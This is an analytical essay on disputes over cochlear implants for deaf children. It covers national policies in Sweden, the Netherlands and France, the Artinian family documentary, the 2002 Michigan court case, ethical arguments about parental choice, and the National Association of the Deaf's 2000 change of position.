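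These children had early devices and got them late by today's standards, so their classroom troubles are a poor guide to how a child implanted at nine months will manage. The shortage of suitable schools is less dated. Sweden had asked families to use sign language before surgery but provided few schools where a child could then use both sign language and spoken Swedish fully.

### How long the bilingual policy lasted

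The signing condition suited an operation on three- and four-year-olds, because families had time to learn and the teams promised little. Tvingstedt and Preisler recall that the first parents were told only that their child would be able to detect sounds in the environment. By the time Tvingstedt and Preisler reported on the school years, more than 80% of children diagnosed as deaf were getting implants, some before their first birthday, and the teams were predicting spoken language for most of them. They suspected that parents with such expectations would be less motivated to sign. Hearing parents whose baby is diagnosed in spring and has surgery in autumn also can't learn much sign language in between.

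Sweden kept its official policy despite this. In 2006 the Swedish agency that evaluates medical technology still advised that children with implants keep using sign language, because results varied and the device could not be worn in some situations. The Language Act of 2009 required public bodies to protect and promote Swedish Sign Language. Schools for the deaf remained open and bilingual, with more room for spoken Swedish.

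Denmark and Norway had adopted similar school policies but moved further away from them than Sweden did. Dammeyer and Ohna report that Denmark accepted sign language as the language of deaf education in 1991, then turned in the 2000s to auditory verbal therapy, in which therapists coach parents to teach their child to listen and speak. Almost all deaf children in Denmark now attend local schools, and the authorities recommend sign language only for the few who benefit too little from their devices or whose parents ask for it. Norway kept its legal right to teaching in sign language but closed its state schools for the deaf. Dammeyer and Ohna link Sweden's greater persistence to its stronger tradition of protecting minority languages.

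*Communication, Information, and Support for Swedish Parents with Deaf or Hard-of-Hearing Children* (Holmström, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 118 parents, 101 of whom had not known sign language before their child was born. Of those 101, only five mainly used sign language at home, while 32 mainly spoke Swedish and 58 mixed speech with signs or sign language. Only 65% said they were told about Swedish Sign Language when they discovered the hearing loss. The state offers parents up to 240 hours of free sign language instruction on top of an introductory course, but most use about 50, often because their child's speech is developing better than they had expected. Preschools where staff sign have been closing.

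The parents volunteered for the survey, partly through the researcher's own social media, so they were probably keener on signing than most. Not all of their children had implants. Even so, a third of them heard nothing about sign language at the start, so clinics can hardly have been treating it as a general precondition for help. By January 2021 Swedish surgeons had given implants to 1,431 children. The Swedish policy lasted in law and in the deaf schools, but the practice of signing first, which had made Sweden unusual, seems to have faded as surgery became routine and was done in infancy.

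The conflict continued, but it is now among hearing parents of deaf children and about language, rather than between Deaf associations and surgeons about surgery. Sweden has two national associations for parents. DHB favours bilingualism, while Barnplantorna, founded for families with implants, takes a medical view. According to Holmström, supporters of each have long accused the other of giving new parents inadequate information. In 2016, Barnplantorna wrote that schools for children with hearing loss could see implanted children only as deviants from the Deaf community.

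### The Dutch talks

Surgeons in Utrecht gave their first patients cochlear implants in 1985, and surgeons in Nijmegen followed two years later. Both hospitals initially treated only adults. Between 1993 and 1996 they gave implants to twenty deaf children, aged three to twelve, in a publicly funded trial. The children heard much better afterwards, and their speech gradually became clearer. But the trial had no control group, and reviewers warned that its conclusions were open to bias.

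In 1996 the council that advised the Dutch government on health insurance recommended paying for children's implants only if research continued. At the end of 1997 the health minister refused to add them to the insurance package because she did not think their value for money had been shown, and she asked for a strictly controlled study. Neither parents nor hospitals were willing to take part, so she kept the programme going with research money and did not approve regular funding until November 1999. By then a team in Nijmegen was planning to interview everyone with a stake in the matter and to present each group's concerns anonymously to the others.

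Stuart Blume, a sociologist at the University of Amsterdam, studied the implant's arrival in the Netherlands, and his two accounts do not quite match. In *Histories of cochlear implantation* (1999), he wrote that Deaf communities in both France and the Netherlands had rejected the implant and protested at its use in children, seeing it as part of their oppression rather than as medical progress. But in *Land of Hope and Glory* (2000), he recalled no overt controversy in the Netherlands when he started his research. Dutch Deaf people had probably disliked the device from the beginning and had more reason to object publicly once surgeons began implanting children. Dutch protests left much less trace than French ones.

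Blume gave equal weight to the views of surgeons and Deaf people, encouraged the two sides to talk, and tried to bring the discussion into politics. He described this as both a research method and a political problem. His histories are therefore a participant's account as well as a researcher's.

His influence on what followed is hard to judge. The Gezondheidsraad gives the key role to FODOK, the organisation of parents of deaf children, which helped start a dialogue between the implant and rehabilitation teams and the Deaf community. This led to a standing platform where the groups could exchange information and opinions, which the council believed was unique in Europe. FODOK was well placed to help because its members had to decide whether their children would get implants, so both surgeons and Deaf leaders had a reason to listen to them.

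The discussion centred on whether implants would inevitably displace sign language. This was a good question to start with because research could help to answer it, and surgeons and Deaf leaders did not have to agree on whether deafness was a defect or a culture. The studies then available suggested that signing did not hold back an implanted child's speech and might even help it, and the groups could agree to treat the implant as an addition to sign language. The council found that Deaf organisations widely accepted implants on those terms.

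The Deaf organisations also got some of what they wanted through politics. Preisler describes a Dutch convention of deaf adults, parents, social workers, policy-makers and doctors. It concluded that the Deaf community was not against implants for children but regarded them as experimental until there were long-term results. A Deaf organisation wrote in support and asked the government to postpone a final decision. The government postponed it for about two years, but the minister gave value for money as her reason, and there is no evidence that the letter influenced her.

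By 2001 the position had softened. The committee of the Gezondheidsraad (Health Council of the Netherlands) held hearings with Deaf and parents' organisations and found them mainly positive about implants for children, provided that parents received complete information and careful support and were free to refuse, and that the state recognised sign language. The council's English summary, *Cochlear implantation in children* (2001), credits the dialogue with preventing the polarisation found elsewhere. The council adopted much of what the organisations had asked for. It recommended that parents have months to consider, that family and child start signing as soon as possible after diagnosis, and that an implant be considered only if hearing aids proved insufficient. It also proposed a national committee to continue the talks.

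This success calls for caution because the council was a government adviser describing its own country, and it inferred the cause from the order of events. It also reported that deaf people still worried about the future of Dutch Sign Language, disliked the medical emphasis, and did not entirely trust the government. Still, unlike in almost all of the American case, stated positions changed over a few years, and the organisations concerned helped to shape the terms.

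### France: the protests

French activists took the opposite course. In October 1993 ear surgeons held the first national information day on implants for parents of deaf children, in Lyon, and a new group called Sourds en Colère ("Deaf and Angry") demonstrated against it. Vennetier (2020), in *Implantation cochléaire et régulation juridique des relations entre les sourds*, describes the group's methods, borrowed from the AIDS campaigners of Act Up-Paris. Protesters in bloodstained white coats pretended to drill into the heads of young deaf people. A banner compared implants to ethnic cleansing. Alexis Estève, who had received an implant at twelve and had it removed at twenty, smashed it with a hammer.

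The group also joined doctors and academics in a more sober campaign. In May 1994 they asked the national ethics committee to treat children's implants as experiments, which would have brought them under a 1988 law on medical research. Vennetier thinks this was mostly tactical for Sourds en Colère, which wanted to end the operations, while some of its allies wanted them regulated. The committee instead recommended that implanted children learn sign language alongside spoken French, because the implant's effectiveness was still uncertain.

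Deaf people celebrated a moral victory. In the Gezondheidsraad's view, it had almost no practical effect, and French parents still faced as much tension as ever in 2001. Vennetier gives the campaign slightly more credit, for pushing the health ministry and its agencies to evaluate the device. Sourds en Colère was dormant by 1997. Ten years later, when the French health authority regarded implants as a standard treatment, some deaf people formed a new association to seek compensation for people who felt implants had harmed them.

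The French protests ended without the protesters getting what they wanted or changing their minds, so an absence of protest is weak evidence of agreement. The Dutch evidence is stronger because it includes what Deaf organisations said they would accept.

### Other explanations

Better devices are the most obvious explanation, other than dialogue, for why the dispute eased, and they must account for some of the change. The Dutch council noted that Deaf and parents' organisations increasingly recognised the benefits of implants. Results improved during the same years that the parties were talking, so nobody can separate the two effects. But devices improved in France too, and French parents were still caught in the dispute in 2001. In Denmark, good results made the argument worse for a time, because some professionals took them as a reason to stop signing with implanted children, which others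 saw as a violation of the children's rights. Better technology may settle whether a device works but start a new dispute about what people should give up for it.

The legal recognition of sign language clearly made the signing condition practicable in Sweden, since a clinic can't ask families to sign if there are no courses, teachers or schools. It seems to have been less effective at preventing conflict. Swedish Deaf organisations opposed children's implants in the 1990s even though their language had had official status since 1981. Finland had written the rights of sign language users into its constitution, but its association of parents of the deaf, according to Preisler, wanted no implants for early-deafened children under fifteen. The Dutch reached the clearest agreement before their state had recognised Dutch Sign Language, which was one of the things the Deaf organisations were asking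 for. Promising recognition may therefore help the two sides agree more than having already granted it.

The slow pace probably helped in the Netherlands. The trial included twenty children in a country of more than 15 million, so Deaf organisations had time to see results before the operation became routine. Sweden is a less convincing case. By mid-1996, 27 children there had implants, about three per million inhabitants, which is roughly the rate the United States had reached by 1993 on the lower of the two available counts. In *The Artificial Ear*, Blume compares six countries, including these three, and his account combines medical, political, economic and cultural factors, which is unsatisfying but probably right.

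Both arrangements were designed around hearing parents, who had to learn what a Deaf life could be like before they chose. Some parents already knew. Holmström's survey included 17 who had signed since before their child was born, many of whom were probably deaf or had deaf parents. More than half of the 17 called the information from clinics poor and limited. One said that staff had hardly mentioned sign language, presented the implant as the child's only chance, and announced that deaf people would disappear.

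## The Artinian family and a Michigan court: who decides for the child

Peter and Nita Artinian, a deaf couple on Long Island, New York, had three deaf children, and the whole family signed. In the late 1990s their eldest child, Heather, who was about five, asked for a cochlear implant. Around the same time, Peter's hearing brother Chris and his wife Mari learned that one of their baby twins was deaf. The director Josh Aronson filmed the extended family for a year and a half and released the documentary *Sound and Fury* in 2000.

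### A family divided

Chris and Mari chose an implant for their son over the objections of Mari's deaf parents, who feared that the boy would lose his deaf identity and wondered how he would talk to them if the implant worked.

Peter and Nita took longer to decide. Peter was an outspoken leader of the anti-implant Deaf community on Long Island, according to the INPUT Archive's description of the film, but the couple put their opposition aside while they looked into the device. Nita considered an implant for herself until she learned she was too old to benefit much. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deafness Issues Intensify 'Sound and Fury'*, the turning point was a conversation with a hearing mother whose daughter was doing well with an implant. The mother told them that Heather would be discouraged from signing, in case it became a crutch. This advice came from the clinics and had little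 to do with the device itself. Official policy in Sweden at the time was that implanted children should sign, so this objection would hardly have arisen there.

Peter's hearing parents were furious. "You don't understand deaf people," Nita told her mother-in-law, and said that she and Peter knew what it was like to grow up deaf in a hearing culture. "You are limiting your children," Peter's mother answered, which Nita denied. The couple refused the implant and moved to Frederick, Maryland, which had a large Deaf community and a signing school. Peter kept his job in New York and joined the family on weekends.

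After about three years they moved back, and both older children got implants on the same day in September 2002. Just before surgery, Heather, who was nine, signed to her parents, "Thank you for doing this for me."

Nita explains the parents' change of mind in Putz's *'Sound and Fury' Update* by saying that she had been overwhelmed by information from both sides and was now ready. Her son Timothy had watched his implanted cousin hold conversations with ease and wanted the same. Heather had also asked again. She later told Harvard Law School that "it was never about being hearing." She said her father had lost a promotion and been told it was because he was deaf, and that she didn't want anyone to have a reason to turn her down.

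According to Aronson's sequel, *Sound and Fury: Six Years Later*, Nita had been lonely in Maryland and had a breakdown. The couple moved in with Peter's parents, and the arguments started again. Peter's father told him that he would do everything he could to help if the children got implants, but would not put up with it if they did not. Peter said that he had calmed down over the years and realised he had to do what was best for his children. All of these reasons probably counted, and it's hard to say how freely the parents chose.

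The family's conflict eased after a rift of about three years, which Peter regretted. Heather recalled in Georgetown University's *Navigating Two Cultures* (2013) that hearing people had criticised her parents for refusing the implant, and that Deaf people then criticised them for agreeing to it. Nita wished she had felt from the start that it was all right to choose the implant. The sequel had major funding from the implant industry, as Pitman points out in the review *Sound and Fury*, so it is not an impartial record of how well things turned out. Chris declined to appear in it.

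Heather's adult account is better evidence. Her doctor had thought an implant at nine was unlikely to give her much speech or hearing, and she needed three years of therapy before she could understand others and be understood. She went to an ordinary school as its only deaf pupil, then to Georgetown, and graduated from Harvard Law School in 2018. She had interpreters for her law school classes, because the implant works best for her one to one or in a small group. She calls herself deaf and still feels at home among deaf people. She had wanted to be a lawyer since she was seven, two years before the operation, so it is unclear how much of her success is due to the implant.

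### The Michigan case

A few weeks after Heather's surgery, a judge in Grand Rapids, Michigan, had to decide whether a court could order implants against a parent's wishes. Lee Larson, a deaf single mother, had two deaf sons, Kyron and Christian, aged three and four. In 2001 she had left them with a carer for a week while she was out of state. The court found that the boys had suffered physical abuse that week and that leaving them with the carer was neglect. It made them temporary wards and, with Larson's consent, put them in foster care while she took parenting classes.

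Neither the school nor the foster home used a language the boys could follow. The local signing programme had no room for them, so before the court became involved they were attending Shawnee Park, a school that taught only through speech and that Larson had attended herself. The law review article *Hearing the Deaf* (Ouellette, 2011) reports that the foster parents did not sign either. The boys made no progress, and according to *Deaf mom fights to keep kids from ear implants* (McClellan, 2002), staff at the school and the foster agency suggested implants, though the school later said it had made no recommendation. Larson refused, and so did the boys' father, who lived in California. In April 2002 Joseph Tevlin, the boys' court-appointed lawyer, asked Judge Kathleen Feeney to order the operations.

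Tevlin argued that the boys needed implants to reach their full potential and that their "window of opportunity" closed at about age four. The assistant prosecutor backed him and argued that Larson's refusal was medical neglect. Their expert testified that without implants the language areas of the boys' brains would not develop fully. The Michigan Deaf Association answered that the brain needs language, not sound, and that the signing in Larson's home was enough.

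The association had the stronger argument in that exchange, since children who see a sign language early reach the usual language milestones. But Larson's side also overstated its case. Robert Hoffmeister, a specialist in Deaf studies at Boston University, told the court that implants did little for children born deaf. That claim was already doubtful in 2002, because a government panel had found seven years earlier that such children benefited from implants and kept improving.

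Larson testified that friends who got implants as teenagers or adults were unhappy with them. She wanted her sons to grow up with self-esteem, not "trying to be something they are not", and thought they could choose implants for themselves when they were older.

None of this decided the case. Michigan Protection and Advocacy Service, an advocacy group for disabled people, pointed the judge to a state statute in an outside brief, *Amicus Curiae Memorandum of Law Asserting No Jurisdiction* (2002). Under Michigan law, courts and agencies may consent to emergency treatment and routine non-surgical care for a foster child, but only a parent or guardian may consent to non-emergency, elective surgery, unless a court has permanently ended the parents' rights. The state agency that ran foster care read the law the same way. The group had found no similar case reported anywhere in the United States.

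On 4 October 2002, after five days of testimony, Judge Feeney refused to order cochlear implant surgery for Larson's deaf sons. She had "no doubt it would be in their best interest to have implants", as McClellan (2002) reported in *Deaf mom gets the 'no' she wants*, but she ruled that the decision belonged to the parent except in an emergency, and this was not one. She also considered that Larson would not take part in the years of training after surgery, and worried that Larson might shun the boys if they had implants, which Larson denied. Feeney suggested moving them to the signing programme. Hall's *Michigan Judge Rules Deaf Boys Needn't Undergo Surgery* (2002) reports that the judge would consider the implants again if Larson permanently lost custody.

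The sensitive period was Tevlin's main argument for urgency, but public arrangements had made the problem worse. The boys were in a school without signing because the signing programme was full, and the court then moved them from a signing mother to foster parents who did not sign. A place in a signing class would have given them language sooner than surgery followed by years of speech training. Feeney seems to have seen this, since she asked the Deaf people who had rallied for Larson to put their energy into providing foster homes for deaf children.

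Feeney received more than 300 letters and emails about the case, and protesters rallied outside in a downpour. "This isn't about implants, this is about parents' rights," said Nancy Bloch, the head of the National Association of the Deaf. In 1991 the association had urged hospitals to refuse implants to early-deafened children even when their parents wanted them, while surgeons had defended the parents' right to choose. The association changed its official position two years before the case, and Deaf organisations now defended that right too. People who disagreed about implants could unite behind parental choice, and some of the protesters wore implants themselves. But anybody who relied on this principle to support Larson also had to accept it for hearing parents who chose surgery.

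Ouellette found that, by 2011, no US court had overridden a parent's refusal of an implant, but refusing can still count against a parent in a custody case. In a 2010 Mississippi case, the court counted a mother's resistance to implants, and the foster parents' support for them, in favour of leaving the child with the foster parents. Courts have also ordered treatment that was not needed to save a child's life. In 1972 New York's highest court ordered facial surgery for a child against the mother's religious objections. The statute that supported Larson's refusal was unusually clear.

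### The open future

The case for overriding parents like Larson usually rests on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future. On this view, parents should keep important options available for the adult their child will become. Feinberg held that some rights belong to children "in trust", meaning that children can't use them yet but other people can destroy them. A child can't marry, for example, but has a right not to be irrevocably promised to a spouse. Feinberg thought the state should step in when parents violate such a right.

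Davis, in *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (1997), applied this to deaf parents who wanted help having a deaf child. She saw the parents' autonomy as conflicting with the child's future autonomy rather than with the child's welfare, so she could leave open whether deafness is a disability or a culture. Either way, she argued, a deaf child will have fewer possible careers, partners and communities. Religious minorities may also raise children narrowly, but those children can leave as adults, while a deaf adult can't simply decide to hear. Ouellette notes that Davis did not argue for compulsory implants.

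In a 2009 post that Ouellette quotes at length, the ethicist Julian Savulescu wanted the law to require implants where they were medically suitable. He compared refusing an implant to refusing an artificial limb for a child who has lost a leg. His main point was that people with implants can switch them off and live as deaf people, but deaf people who never had implants can't easily become hearing later.

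This is a strong argument against parents who refuse, but the asymmetry applies only to sound, not to language. Adults who switch off their implants get silence, but not a childhood in sign language, the friends they would have made at a signing school, or the ease of a native signer. Parents who choose an implant and keep their child away from signing therefore also close off an option. If the implant works badly, they may leave the child without full access to any language, which is worse than either future they were choosing between.

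The operation can also close off physical options, because it generally destroys whatever natural hearing remains in the ear. Harlan Lane told the *Boston Globe* in 2002 that this could rule out later treatments to restore natural hearing. Such treatments were speculative then, but the approval of a gene therapy in 2026 strengthens his point.

Applied consistently, the open-future argument favours giving a child both an implant and a sign language. It counts equally against Larson and against the clinics that told parents not to sign. The Artinians had an example in the family in Mari, a hearing woman who had signed with her deaf parents since infancy. Peter eventually reached a similar view. In a passage of the sequel quoted in the student essay *To Hear the Deaf*, he said that Heather had been only in the Deaf world before and could now be in both.

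Even so, the argument can't settle every case, because nobody can keep all of a child's options open. In *Deafness, culture, and choice* (2002), Levy points out that parents start shaping a child's future at birth, and that it is not obvious what respecting an open future requires of them. Somebody has to judge which options matter. A test that counts only possible jobs and partners will nearly always favor the majority's way of life, and parents in any small minority will look as if they are harming their children. Spoken language does seem to matter, because so much else depends on it, but so does a language the child can follow without effort.

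### The cost of waiting

Larson's plan to let her sons decide later appeals to people who think nobody should choose a child's cultural identity. Some ethicists go further and argue that deaf children should grow up among Deaf people without implants until they can consent. But an implant is much less useful at eighteen than at one. As Bradfield (2021) points out in *Hearing Parents' Voices*, deferring the operation respects the child's future autonomy but reduces the chance that it will succeed.

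The Artinians' outcomes follow the order the research would predict, with those implanted younger doing better with speech. Chris's son Peter got his implant at about a year and a half. At seven he could talk with anyone, use the telephone and read well above his grade level, though he had difficulty in noisy rooms. Heather got hers at nine. At eleven she used a school interpreter about half the time and could talk on the telephone with her grandmother, but had trouble with unfamiliar voices. Nita, who got hers as an adult, needed a year and a half to make any sense of sound. She eventually recognised birdsong and running water and found lip-reading easier. These are only three people, and little Peter had hearing parents speaking to him all day.

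How much a child loses by waiting for an implant depends on whether the child has a language in the meantime. Heather had signed since she was a baby, so the delay made speech harder but did not deprive her of a language. A deaf child whose hearing parents don't sign may have hardly any language during each year without an implant. Waiting for the child's consent is therefore a serious option mainly for signing families, and most deaf children are not born into one.

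One benefit of the delay was that the implant was partly Heather's own choice, which may have helped her through three years of therapy. But she had changed her mind more than once. She asked for an implant at about five, while living on Long Island. By the end of the film, with her family opposed and about to join a signing community, she had agreed to do without one. She asked again after the family returned to New York. A five-year-old's wishes deserve attention, though they may depend heavily on who is around her, and babies cannot express any. Children young enough to get the full benefit of an implant are too young to give full consent.

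Some parents who choose an implant make a similar mistake by putting off sign language until they can see whether the implant works, which usually takes a year or more. If it doesn't work well, their child has lost part of the sensitive period for learning language, just as when parents delay the surgery.

### Whose child?

Lane and the ethicist Michael Grodin instead started from the deaf child's tie to the Deaf community. Davis denied that deafness alone could create such a tie.

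The two Michigan boys are the easiest case for Lane and Grodin. They signed at home with a Deaf mother who took them into Deaf life, so they belonged to the community by upbringing as well as by deafness, and Davis's objection doesn't apply to them. But Larson didn't need Lane and Grodin's argument, because she already had a parent's right to refuse. The argument would make a practical difference only where hearing parents want an implant, and Davis's objection is most persuasive for a baby who has never met a Deaf person.

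Lane and Grodin also observed that Deaf parents typically hope for deaf children, who can share their language and experience. Hearing parents can want hearing children for the same reason. "It's always about the parents wanting to relate to their child," Heather said of the dispute. Bradfield cites research suggesting that an implant may bring a deaf child closer to hearing parents, and argues that it may estrange a child from Deaf ones. If closeness is what matters, both Chris and the younger Peter's uncle were right at first, and the right decision depends on the family rather than on the child's hearing. That rule is hard to apply to children who move between families. The Larson boys had a Deaf mother and hearing foster parents, and in 2002 nobody knew who would raise them.

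A community's claim on deaf children would also count against Deaf parents who choose implants. Mitchiner and Sass-Lehrer, in *My Child Can Have More Choices*, interviewed three such families. Mitchiner, who is Deaf and had deaf parents, used to feel betrayed by doctors who implanted children, and recalls that the Deaf community seemed not to want contact with families who chose the operation. Her view softened over time. Levy, in another article that Ouellette discusses, argued that Deaf culture is valuable and implants do threaten it, but that activists have no right to make children bear the burden of preserving it. This seems right about any single child, though what a society owes to a shrinking language community is a separate question.

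### The zone of parental discretion

Most of these arguments are about which choice is best. The ethicist Lynn Gillam instead proposed a "zone of parental discretion", in which parents' decisions stand if they are good enough, even if not the best. Her two tests are whether going along with the parents would harm the child, and whether overriding them would do more harm than it prevents. For the first, Gillam draws on the paediatrician Douglas Diekema, who thinks the state should intervene only to prevent harm that is significant, serious, imminent and preventable.

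Bradfield applied this to implants and concluded that refusal falls inside the zone. Bradfield thinks refusing is probably worse for the child's prospects, but that a loving home, Deaf culture and assistive technology make up for part of the loss. Forced surgery would damage the relationship between parent and child, and it might not work, because an implant needs years of practice at home. Larson's lawyer had similarly argued that if the court ordered implants and then sent the boys home, Larson could face new neglect charges for failing to provide speech training she did not believe in and could hardly give.

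Ouellette reaches much the same conclusion as Bradfield, although she thought the benefits for early-deafened children "questionable at best", which was too pessimistic by 2011, and Bradfield accepts that implants improve children's lives. Their agreement suggests that the case against forced surgery does not depend on implants working poorly.

Choosing an implant falls inside the zone even more clearly, given the benefits and the low rate of serious complications. But the first test excludes some parents on both sides. Hearing parents who refuse an implant and don't learn to sign put their child at risk of language deprivation, a serious and preventable harm. So do parents who choose an implant and still refuse to sign when it gives the child little speech. Larson, who signed, fits the zone better than either group. The tests therefore focus on whether the child has a language now, which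 a court or a social worker can check more easily than what an implant will achieve in ten years.

One weakness is Diekema's word "imminent", which suits a child who needs a blood transfusion tonight but not language deprivation, which builds up over months and can't be undone later. Michigan law had the same gap. It treated surgery as either emergency or elective, and implants counted as elective even though parents could not delay them without harm.

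*Do You Hear the People Sing?* (Zimmerman, 2009), a law student's article, also opposed forced surgery but suggested letting grown children sue parents who had refused implants for them. A fair law would then also have to let grown children sue parents who had never let them sign. The threat of either lawsuit would push parents towards whatever a future jury seemed likely to approve of, weakening the discretion the article meant to protect.

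The zone can also shrink as treatments change. Much of Bradfield's argument rests on the years of effort that implants require of parents. If a treatment worked with little follow-up, as a gene therapy might, forcing it on a family would still be an intrusion, but it would be harder to argue that the treatment would fail without the parents' help.

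## Why the National Association of the Deaf changed its position in 2000

In October 2000 the National Association of the Deaf published a new position on cochlear implants. It now recognised parents' right to an informed choice, made with knowledge of all the options, including life without the technology. The full text is in CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001), the transcript of a telephone conference that the US public health agency held for people who work on detecting deafness in babies.

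| Subject | 1991 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Hospitals should refuse to implant early-deafened children | Parents decide, and the association respects a choice of implant |
| The device | Highly experimental, with no evidence of material benefit for early-deafened children | A tool that delivers sound, with no guarantee of understanding speech |
| The FDA | Should withdraw its approval | No demand |
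| Culture | Society should not alter a child to move them into the majority | No such argument; people with implants can be active in the Deaf community |
| Signing | Implants and speech training may delay it | Parents and professionals should keep signing with implanted children |
| Research | No public money for further implants in early-deafened children, except in small controlled studies | Long-term studies independent of manufacturers, with signing children without implants for comparison |

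The most important change is that the new paper drops the cultural argument. It does not reject implants on principle. Its remaining claims are mostly about how well implants work, what else a deaf child needs and who should advise the parents. Researchers can test many of these claims.

The association did not mention its earlier paper or explain why it had changed its position. The closest it came to giving a reason was to say that implants were improving, gaining "mainstream acceptance" and becoming "part of today's reality".

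The 2000 statement was still hardly enthusiastic about implants. The association credited captions, email, pagers and hearing aids with helping to level the playing field for deaf people, but called the implant's role in this only "evolving". It wrote that an implant was "not a cure" and that a child with one was still deaf. It also warned that learning to speak would be arduous for a child deafened early, and that the operation might destroy any remaining hearing, so parents of such children had "a reasonable basis" for refusing. The association kept its criticism of the medical view, complaining that many doctors still believed deaf people needed to be "fixed".

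### What the association asked of clinics

The association wrote that doctors might be experts on "the mysteries of the inner ear" but not on "the inner lives of deaf children and adults". It wanted doctors to refer parents to other specialists before surgery, and it encouraged parents to meet successful deaf adults, with and without implants. It also said that medical schools should teach the social and psychological side of deafness, and that people who could communicate with deaf patients should train implant centre staff to counsel families.

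The association also wanted clinics to give each child a proper trial of hearing aids, describe the likely benefits of an implant cautiously, and employ psychologists and rehabilitation specialists as well as surgeons. It wanted families to have access to counselling throughout childhood. If an implant failed to give a child language, it thought the team was "morally obligated" to recognise this and offer another way to learn one. This seems the most useful of the demands, because it deals with the worst outcome of the operation and does not require agreement about Deaf culture.

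### What parents had met with

*Children With Cochlear Implants* (Christiansen and Leigh 2004), by a sociologist and a psychologist at Gallaudet University, provides the best evidence about families just before the association changed its position. In spring 1999 the university's research institute sent a twelve-page questionnaire to 1,841 parents of implanted children, and 439 replied (24%). Later that year Christiansen and Leigh held 56 interviews, averaging 90 minutes, with the parents of 62 implanted children and one child without an implant. All but one of the parents were hearing.

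Christiansen and Leigh admit that both samples were "clearly biased in favor of implants" because parents with bad experiences were hard to recruit. Most interviewees had also volunteered through the questionnaire, so the interviews add detail to the survey but can't independently confirm it.

About half of the parents had not met any deaf adult before they decided, which supports the association's 1991 complaint that hearing parents often knew little about Deaf people. In the survey, 29% of parents had met deaf adults who opposed implanting children, 24% had met supporters and 16% had met neutral ones. One parent said that members of the Deaf community had called them "child abusers" and "butchers". Another was grateful for Deaf people's warnings as a reason to "slow down this speeding train". Some parents certainly met with abuse, but Christiansen and Leigh do not report how many.

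The hostility worked against the association's aims. A mother whom Deaf adults have called a butcher is unlikely to ask them for advice on sign language, and she still has to decide how to raise her child.

*Cochlear Implants in Children*, Christiansen and Leigh's 2002 book based on this research, gives a fairly favourable picture of the implant centres. In the chapter *The Cochlear Implant Center, Surgery, and Short-Term Post-Implant Outcomes*, most of the interviewed parents said their centre had guaranteed nothing, explained the drawbacks and left the decision to them. Almost 90% of the surveyed parents were satisfied with the counselling before surgery. One centre required parents to read papers from the association, an audiologists' academy and an implant users' club, which was roughly what the association had asked of hospitals in 1991.

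But only about a third of parents said a psychologist or a teacher of the deaf at the centre had helped their child prepare for the implant and use it. While 69% were very familiar with the possible medical harms, only 49% were very familiar with the social ones. The harshest account came from the mother of a boy without an implant. She said the centre had presented the device as "a gift from God" and made the family feel that refusing it would almost be neglect. Hers is only one account, but a survey of parents who chose implants would not reach others like her.

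### Gallaudet in the same year

In the spring and summer of 2000, a few months before the association published its new position, Christiansen and Leigh sent a questionnaire to a mostly random sample of Gallaudet's staff, students and alumni. They asked whether the university should do more to encourage students with implants to attend, and 54% of deaf, 65% of hard-of-hearing and 71% of hearing respondents agreed. They also asked whether staff should speak while signing whenever possible, to help students who relied more on speech, and 63% of deaf respondents disagreed, compared with 24% of hard-of-hearing and 31% of hearing respondents.

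Deaf people at Gallaudet, then, were mostly willing to have implant users among them but not to sign differently for them. Christiansen and Leigh conclude that the university had become much more open-minded than five or ten years earlier. That is plausible, but they had no earlier survey to compare with.

Gallaudet University's national centre for deaf education opened a Cochlear Implant Education Center in 2000. Two of its staff, Nussbaum and Scott (2011), explain in *The Cochlear Implant Education Center* that professionals were recommending speech-only teaching for implanted children in general, although it suited only some of them. The centre worked out how to teach implanted children in both sign and speech. It supported 20 to 30 implanted pupils a year at Gallaudet's two demonstration schools, and by 2011 it had been in contact with more than 10,000 professionals and families around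 the country. The university's public relations director told CBS News that Gallaudet had no stand on implants and tried to be a forum for debate.

### Explanations for the change

Doctors tend to attribute the change to better results. In ENTtoday (2007), a magazine for ear, nose and throat specialists, Dr Gianoli said that opposition was dying down because results were now "so fantastic". This explanation is partly right. Karen Kirk, who spoke about outcomes at the 2001 telephone conference, recalled that the first implanted children had picked up the rhythm of speech and some vowels but could understand very little speech by listening alone. She said that devices had since improved tremendously and that surgeons were accepting much younger children. By 2000 the association could hardly have repeated its claim that early-deafened children got no material benefit.

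But better results can't fully explain the change, because the association did not seem very impressed by them. It still thought that early-deafened children had poor prospects of learning to speak, and wrote only that improvements "may later result in better outcomes". Better results also don't address the cultural objection.

Christiansen and Leigh put more weight on the discovery that an implant did not cut a child off from Deaf people. In their survey, 52% of the children had used some signing before the operation, and about half still signed after it. About a third had only deaf classmates, and another 38% had both deaf and hearing ones. The association made the same point in its new paper, saying that many people with implants sign and are active in the Deaf community. This is the best explanation for why the cultural argument is missing, because the community had much less to fear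 from the operation if implanted children could still become Deaf adults.

But the reassurance may have been temporary. The typical child in the interviews had received the implant at age four, after several years in which the family might have learned to sign. In Sweden, signing declined once surgeons began implanting infants, and American surgeons were already moving toward implanting infants too.

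The growing number of children with implants must have mattered too. By April 2009 roughly 25,500 children in the United States had them, according to Nussbaum and Scott, compared with 2,500 at most in 1993. Sorkin (2013), in *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market*, estimates that hospitals tested the hearing of 7.5% of American babies in their first month in 1997 and 97% ten years later. More and more hearing parents would learn that their child was deaf within a few weeks of birth, and doctors would usually reach them first. If the association had condemned parents who chose surgery, it would have lost any influence over how they raised their children.

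If the association had kept its earlier position, it would also have lost future members. One respondent to the Gallaudet questionnaire wrote that the university had to prepare for a more diverse student body "if it wants to continue to exist". The association had a similar interest in accepting a more diverse membership, and in 2000 it declared that it welcomed everyone regardless of their "use of technologies".

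Gallaudet's implant centre is a less likely cause of the change, because it opened the same year and had little time to influence the association. Probably both the centre and the new position were responses to the growing number of implanted children, and the centre later helped the new approach last by showing teachers how to carry it out.

The least flattering explanation is that the association had lost. It had asked the FDA to withdraw its approval, and the FDA had instead lowered the minimum age twice. In 2009 the Cochlear Implant Education Center held a conference on signing with implanted children. According to the notes in the center's *Cochlear Implants and Sign Language*, one speaker was Ben Bahan, a Deaf scholar who had defended the cultural view in print with Harlan Lane in 1998. He described some Deaf people who understood and supported implants, some who had given up and said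 "the system has beaten us", and some who were still fighting. We can't tell from an official position how many members were in each group.

Christiansen and Leigh studied parents and the university, not the association's board, so any ranking of these causes is partly guesswork. The growing number of families with implanted children probably made the old position too damaging to keep, and seeing implanted children sign probably made it easier to give up. Better results mainly removed the basis for claiming that the operation was still experimental.

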